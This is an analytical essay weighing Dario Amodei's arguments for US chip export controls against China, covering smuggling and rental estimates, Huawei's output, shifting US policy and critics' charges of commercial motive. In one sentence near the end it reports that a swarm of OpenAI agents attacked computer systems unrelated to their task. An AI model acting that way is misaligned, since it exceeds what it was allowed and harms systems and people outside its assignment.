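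If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, Amodei was wrong about how much trade smugglers could hide. At his price of $20,000 each, 466,000 chips cost about $9 billion, but at the roughly $31,000 each implied by the Super Micro case, they cost nearly $15 billion. The higher figure is around the level he thought hard to hide, and on Epoch AI's assumptions most of the trade escaped notice. His prediction that smugglers could not deliver a million chips has held up somewhat better. Smuggling in 2025 came to about 480,000 H100-equivalents, and another year like it would take the total past 1.1 million. Epoch AI does not predict this, because investigators have broken up several large operations and the US has loosened some of the rules that made smuggling profitable.

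### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use banned chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk raised this with Amodei, citing ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as the largest customer of the American cloud company Oracle. Amodei was "less immediately concerned" about renting than about sales. He said the US can cut off access to rented chips instantly, whereas a company that owns its chips can keep training new models. He conceded that customers keep any models they have already trained, and that the US would eventually have to stop such rentals, at least on a large scale.

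He also pointed out that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework restricted such arrangements in many countries. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the framework, warning that a delay would give China time to smuggle chips through third countries. That May, the administration announced that it would not enforce the framework.

For the next eighteen months, renting was generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Megaspeed rented Nvidia servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in the region on chips they could not legally import. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

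The US finally issued a rule on remote access to GPUs in November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. The threshold is 12 million units on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. It applies across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it just by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

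The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except those to qualifying American buyers. In the Lui case, prosecutors say the servers went first to Malaysia and Singapore, where shipments needed no licence at the time.

The rule supports Amodei's point that the US can withdraw access to rented chips, but it came almost 22 months after his essay. Chinese companies keep whatever they trained in those months, which include most of 2026, the first of the years he considers decisive. The rule also may not last. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued it under pressure, after reports that the department had ignored smuggling, and just as President Trump left to meet President Xi. Trump often takes such measures before these meetings, so he could use this one to bargain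 with Xi.

### Chips made in China

One widely shared Chinese rebuttal to the essay, by an unnamed AI engineer, appears in full in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*. The engineer agrees with Amodei that DeepSeek reached a predictable point through excellent engineering, and that the controls make good chips harder to get and may delay some breakthroughs. But the engineer argues that a country cannot block another from developing AI as it can block nuclear weapons, since AI develops more like energy or cloud computing. In the engineer's view, capital markets, supply chains and China's own hardware would eventually defeat any blockade, so the US would not monopolise AI and export controls could change only the pace of its development.

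When Schneider raised Nvidia's version of this argument, that refusing to sell to China creates customers for Huawei, Amodei said that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years. But he expected the contest over AI to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest, so he called 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant".

The two men disagree mainly about how soon AI will matter most. If very powerful AI arrives when Amodei expects and gives its owners a lasting advantage, the controls will have succeeded even if the engineer is right about the long run. If AI's effects take decades to spread, the controls will have gained the US a delay of limited value and given Chinese chipmakers a protected market in which to grow.

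On the shorter timescale, the evidence favours Amodei. Anthropic's May 2026 paper states that Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It attributes these figures only to an analysis of the two companies' plans, but they match those in Chris McGuire's December 2025 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, which argued that the US should keep the controls. McGuire assumed very high Chinese output, including twice the highest public estimate for 2025, to show that Huawei would still fall far behind. Anthropic's paper doesn't mention these generous assumptions, which would have strengthened its case.

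Epoch AI, which sells neither chips nor AI models, made its own estimate from Huawei's supplies of memory.

| Year | Huawei's output, CFR's assumption | Share of Nvidia's computing power, CFR | Huawei's output, Epoch AI's estimate | Share of Nvidia's computing power, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 chips | about 5% | 800,000 chips | not given |
| 2026 | 2 million chips | 4% | 1.5 million chips | under 4%, at most 6% |
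| 2027 | 4 million chips | 2% | not given | not given |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million are equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

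The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which the controls also cover. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory instead. Another 430,000 depend on leftover stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

SemiAnalysis calculated that SMIC could make millions of Ascend processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with less than half of its advanced capacity. This is compatible with a memory shortage limiting Huawei's output, because the dies are useless for AI without memory. But it suggests that output could rise quickly if Chinese companies learned to make high-bandwidth memory in quantity. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease by 2028, and thinks the constraint will by then have started to shift from memory to the low performance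 of each chip.

The engineer's side can point to Huawei's growing share of the Chinese market. Forkast cites a Bernstein Research projection that Chinese suppliers' share will rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% in 2027, and reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the market to Huawei. Tom's Hardware says Huawei's latest chip has become Chinese companies' preferred choice for inference, the running of finished models. But a supplier can win half of a market mainly because its strongest competitor has left. These figures show that China is becoming less dependent on Nvidia, as the engineer predicted, but they are weak evidence of whether it has enough compute to match the US.

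### What the US allowed China to buy

Legal sales make it harder to judge the controls, because US policy changed direction several times after the essay. Amodei's case for banning the H20 looks stronger in hindsight. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the US restricted them in April 2025. These had the combined processing power of about 220,000 H100s. RAND's ratio of 6.7 H20s to one H100 implies that China legally imported nearly 1.5 million of the chips. H20s run finished models well but are not much use for training large ones.

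After the US reversed the H20 restriction that July, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. In December the Trump administration went further and allowed sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and more memory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) explains that each chip must pass through a testing laboratory in the US, where the government collects a 25% tariff. Some researchers estimated that Chinese buyers could get just under a million H200s legally, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to that point.

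Grunewald estimates that far fewer, about 40,000, had been delivered to mainland China by November 2026. Shipments stalled while Beijing promoted Chinese hardware, and Tom's Hardware reports that officials pushed for domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. Amodei had counted on American controls alone to keep chips out, but in 2026 the Chinese government kept out most of the H200s that Washington was willing to sell.

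As of December 2026, the H200 remains available under licence, the newer Blackwell chips remain banned, and the November rule covers large rentals abroad. The same rule formally repealed most of the Diffusion Framework.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of just under two million H100s at the end of 2025, about a third of it smuggled. Huawei's production in 2026 would add nearly another million. If "millions of chips" means the country's total stock in H100 equivalents, China has them or soon will. But Amodei was describing what it would take to build one very powerful AI system, and he expected several American companies to have that many chips each. China's chips are divided among many companies, and no single company has a million in any of these estimates.

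## The charge that Amodei was hawkish and self-interested

Critics attacked Amodei's motives as well as his arguments, because any rule that keeps chips from DeepSeek also slows down a competitor of Anthropic. Some thought he was protecting his business. Others objected that he presented American and Chinese dominance as the only options, or that the head of a company that claims to put safety first was urging his country on in an arms race.

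### A competitor's verdict on R1

*Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* made the most detailed case that Amodei had a commercial motive. When R1 came out, Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model. R1 suggested that a company could build one cheaply and without relying on human feedback, a training method Amodei had helped to invent. According to the piece, Anthropic also charged the highest prices in the world for access to its models, while DeepSeek charged some of the lowest. The piece concluded that Amodei had to play down R1 before Anthropic released its own reasoning model, and called his essay a "declaration of war". It also predicted that Anthropic would build reasoning into its next main model instead of selling it separately, which Anthropic did in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

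Amodei gave R1 less credit than others did, and he left out its forerunner, R1-Zero. A reader commenting on a copy of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was "deliberately underemphasizing" it. But belittling R1 didn't help his case for export controls, which depends on Chinese engineers being good enough to catch up if they get the chips. If he had only wanted tighter controls, he would have had reason to exaggerate what DeepSeek had done. Playing R1 down makes more sense as reassurance for Anthropic's customers and investors, though it may simply have been his opinion.

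Geopolitechs collected reactions from WeChat groups of Chinese AI engineers, product managers and investors. Many of them thought Amodei was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts, and found the essay small-minded. One said, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." Another grouped him with Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang as American technology executives who had picked a political side. One observer chose these anonymous remarks, so they are poor evidence of how common the view was.

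Thomas Wolf made a narrower complaint. In *Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face on Dario's "On DeepSeek and Export Controls"*, he described himself as a big user of Claude but found the essay "quite painful to read". He objected that Amodei compared DeepSeek's published training cost with a vague figure of his own and relied mostly on evaluations that Anthropic had not published. The essay left him less convinced of the American lead. Wolf slightly overstated the problem with the evaluations, since Amodei refers to "internal and external evals", though without naming any. Wolf also has an interest in the debate, because Hugging Face distributes open models.

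Amodei's self-interest doesn't make his claims false, but it matters for those that nobody else can check. Whether V3 was "on-trend at best" depends on the exact cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Amodei gave only a rough figure, so readers had good reason to discount his judgement. The objection is much weaker against his case for the controls. Epoch AI, prosecutors and reporters have since investigated how many chips smugglers can move and how many Huawei can make, and readers can use their findings without trusting Anthropic.

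### What Anthropic gains and what it has given up

Anthropic stands to gain from the controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek might now belong among the few companies able to train leading models, and that Anthropic's main competitors were whoever released strong models. By his own account, a DeepSeek with fewer chips means less competition. The controls may also leave more chips for American companies. Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the hardware Chinese companies can no longer rent abroad "could end up with American companies", which have trouble building enough data centres at home.

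However, the controls benefit OpenAI, Google and xAI in the same way, and they are much closer rivals. Amodei said in January 2026 that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal" to a Chinese competitor, according to TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). As chief executive, he had a commercial reason to say so. If the claim is true, the controls protected little of Anthropic's existing revenue, although they could protect much of its future revenue.

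Anthropic has turned away some business. It already barred users in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world with majority owners based in China or another restricted region. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate hearing that no other frontier AI company had done this. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The ban also serves Anthropic's interests by making it harder for Chinese rivals to distil Claude through foreign subsidiaries.

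Amodei's position on open models is better evidence against a purely commercial motive. In 2026, while Trump administration officials were arguing over what to do about Chinese open models, he published a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors from the American market. According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, he thought protectionist bans would do nothing about the dangers that worried him most.

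### Nvidia, Jensen Huang and David Sacks

Nvidia had the opposite interest, because every restriction reduced its sales. On 30 April 2025 Anthropic published a post calling for tighter controls and stricter enforcement. The post mentioned smugglers who had hidden chips in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nolan (2025) reported in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* that Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" and of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic replied that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company".

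Nvidia was lobbying too. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the Diffusion Framework would force American chipmakers to retreat from the rest of the world, as they were already retreating from China. Anthropic's account was closer to the facts. Nvidia ridiculed the idea that anyone could smuggle large, heavy electronics in such ways, but prosecutors later described traders moving whole servers with false paperwork, which is a more serious problem than the one Nvidia mocked.

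Huang made the charge personal in June, at the Viva Technology conference in Paris. Responding to a question about Amodei's forecast that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs, not about chips, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and that Amodei "believes that AI is so scary that only they should do it" (Nusca, 2025, *Jensen Huang has a bone to pick with Dario Amodei*). Anthropic replied that Huang was putting words into Amodei's mouth, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning*.

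In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to capture its regulators. The dispute began with an essay on the dangers of AI by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, and was mostly about regulation by American states. Amodei replied a week later in a public statement that mentioned, among other things, the Chinese-owned customers Anthropic had given up. Huang and Sacks helped to spread the idea that Anthropic's warnings were self-serving, but neither exchange dealt with whether Amodei's claims about China were correct.

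In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, according to eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026). Two months later Amodei publicly attacked Nvidia's sales to China, which is hard to explain as an attempt to make money.

### Whether there were only two possible worlds

A writer at 404 Media called the essay "pretty diplomatic" and noted that it did not vilify Chinese researchers, but objected to the choice it offered between an all-powerful AI with American owners and one with Chinese owners. American companies also sell AI for military use, and OpenAI had already formed a partnership with the defence company Anduril. The writer would reluctantly pick the American version, but asked why people could not refuse to turn AI into a weapon at all, starting with the companies in their own country. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes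 Amodei's thinking as common among American policymakers and think tanks, many of whom assume that whoever first builds something like human-level general AI wins.

Amodei partly answered this charge when he told ChinaTalk that the US could be at most two years ahead, and that in the long run the world would need some form of international governance of AI. He wanted the US to negotiate it from a position of strength, and said the plan was not to "crush our adversaries". These comments go well beyond the essay, where he hopes that a temporary lead might become a lasting one, so someone who read only the essay could fairly conclude that he wanted permanent American dominance.

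Amodei's two scenarios have also proved too simple. China has many chips, though they are spread among many companies, and its developers release models not far behind the American ones. The situation falls between a world in which only the US and its allies have powerful AI and one in which the two sides are equal.

Wolf rejected the idea of a contest between nations for a different reason. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, and developers around the world had already made several hundred variants. He wrote that the arms-race interpretation might have made sense if both DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models had been closed. Hugging Face was working to reproduce the parts of R1 that DeepSeek had kept private. Wolf also argued that open models make societies more resilient, because a failure at one company's data centres cannot take them all down.

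Amodei called the question of open weights mostly "a red herring". He said that in Anthropic's experience, a model's strength accounted for 80 to 90% of its importance as a competitor. He argued that somebody still has to run an open model on many chips, and that having the weights on a flash drive does little to help a citizen of an autocracy resist the government. He added that companies that begin with open weights often stop when they need to make a profit. DeepSeek had not stopped by September 2026, when it released V4.1-Flash.

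Wolf was right that open weights spread finished models and the knowledge of how to build them. But the export controls restrict the computing power needed to train a successor or run millions of copies, which downloading a model does not provide. Wolf's argument would be stronger if governments would reliably let companies publish models with real military value.

### Buying time by staying ahead

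Jordan Schneider put the third charge to Amodei directly in a ChinaTalk interview released on 5 February, a week after the essay (Schneider, 2025). He said that people who worry about AI safety, including Amodei, had warned against a race for years, and asked why Amodei was now helping one side to win.

Amodei replied that a close race was the most dangerous kind, because neither side could slow down without falling behind. US law can make American companies slow down together, but no law binds both the US and China. He favoured trying to cooperate, and thought treaties might make things 10% safer, but he did not expect rival powers to hold back without overwhelming evidence of danger. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. He preferred to rely as far as possible on holding the rival back, because speeding up leaves less time for caution. If the US were two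 years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make its own systems safe.

This answer is coherent, but its numbers are optimistic. Two years was the largest lead Amodei thought possible. A tenfold advantage in computing power might be worth only six to 15 months, based on Epoch AI's and MIRI's estimates of algorithmic progress. *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (Harvey, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind. The six-month pause would use up that entire lead. The US government would also have to make companies spend the time on safety, since a company ahead of China may still be racing its American rivals, which export controls do not prevent.

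Some safety measures may not need so much time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety advocates' concrete demands would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in compute. If so, the US can adopt ordinary safety rules without losing much ground, whether or not the export controls work well, and Amodei's argument matters mainly for a deliberate slowdown.

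The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports the export controls but objects to Amodei's adversarial framing. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of a later Amodei essay from January 2026, he agrees that the US should not sell chips to China, writing "It really is this simple." But he doubts that "an aggressively adversarial framing" will lead to a good outcome. He notes that the US is the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others, and he criticises Amodei for treating the race as something nobody can stop. Mowshowitz has no AI company to protect, so his support is evidence that a person can favour the controls for reasons other than profit.

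Amodei did try to limit the hostility, writing in the 2025 essay that he did not see DeepSeek's staff as adversaries and that they seemed to be "smart, curious researchers". He objected to the authoritarian government they answer to. He told Schneider that he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, and happier still if its engineers came to work in the US.

He also explained how China could share in the benefits of AI without the military risk. American companies could keep control of their models and rent them to Chinese users for work on new drugs or more efficient energy production, while blocking requests about weapons. Anthropic, however, prohibits access from China and has since extended that ban to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere, so a Chinese cancer researcher cannot legitimately use Claude. Amodei may intend to allow such trade later, but his company's current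 practice falls well short of the promise in his essay.

### The same argument in 2026

Amodei's language became harsher after the Trump administration decided to allow sales of the H200 to China. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called the decision "crazy" and "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). The comparison conveys how much damage he thought the sales could do, but it describes the chips poorly. A nuclear weapon has one use, whereas Chinese companies use AI chips mostly for ordinary business. Amodei himself wants China to have the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

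In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a long essay published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was now speeding up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed placing outside evaluators in each company, then agreeing limits among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with China. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei had still considered a slowdown fundamentally impossible in January, because autocracies would carry on regardless.

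In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and remote access. As he had explained to Schneider, democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, so a larger lead would allow a longer slowdown. He thought the measures could widen the American lead over the next three to five years, which he called the period when AI matters most geopolitically. In early 2025 he had expected that period to come in 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 at the latest. The new period runs to 2031, so he had become less definite about the timing, and much of the case for the controls depends on it.

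China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) points out that the ministry was treating one executive's blog post as White House policy. The state-run Global Times revived the accusation of commercial motive in a report that People's Daily republished as *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open models competing with it on cost and performance. Liu Shaoshan, a former colleague of Amodei's, argued that a company raises its own value by describing its product as decisive for national security.

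Western critics were more willing to believe that Amodei was sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks his concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic was preparing to go public and he was "not worried enough to delay". Karpf mainly objects that the proposed rules would suit Anthropic, and he says little about chips. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the US must keep up with China but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would lead in, or how a better model would become military power without the necessary factories, energy and supply chains. Bauschard adds that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act against Taiwan, for example, before it was too late.

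The commercial charge had therefore changed little since 2025, except that Anthropic was now a leading company about to go public instead of one that lacked a reasoning model. The complaint about racing had changed more, because critics could no longer say that Amodei simply wanted to go faster. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, instead accused him of asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold it back. Others criticized him from the opposite side, as Leavy (2026) did in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

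Amodei kept both parts of the plan. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) again asks the US to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". He welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The two governments took those steps with the chip controls still in force, so the contradiction Xiang describes does not rule out all coordination. But a hotline requires very little of China, far less than agreeing to slow down while the US openly tries to extend its lead.
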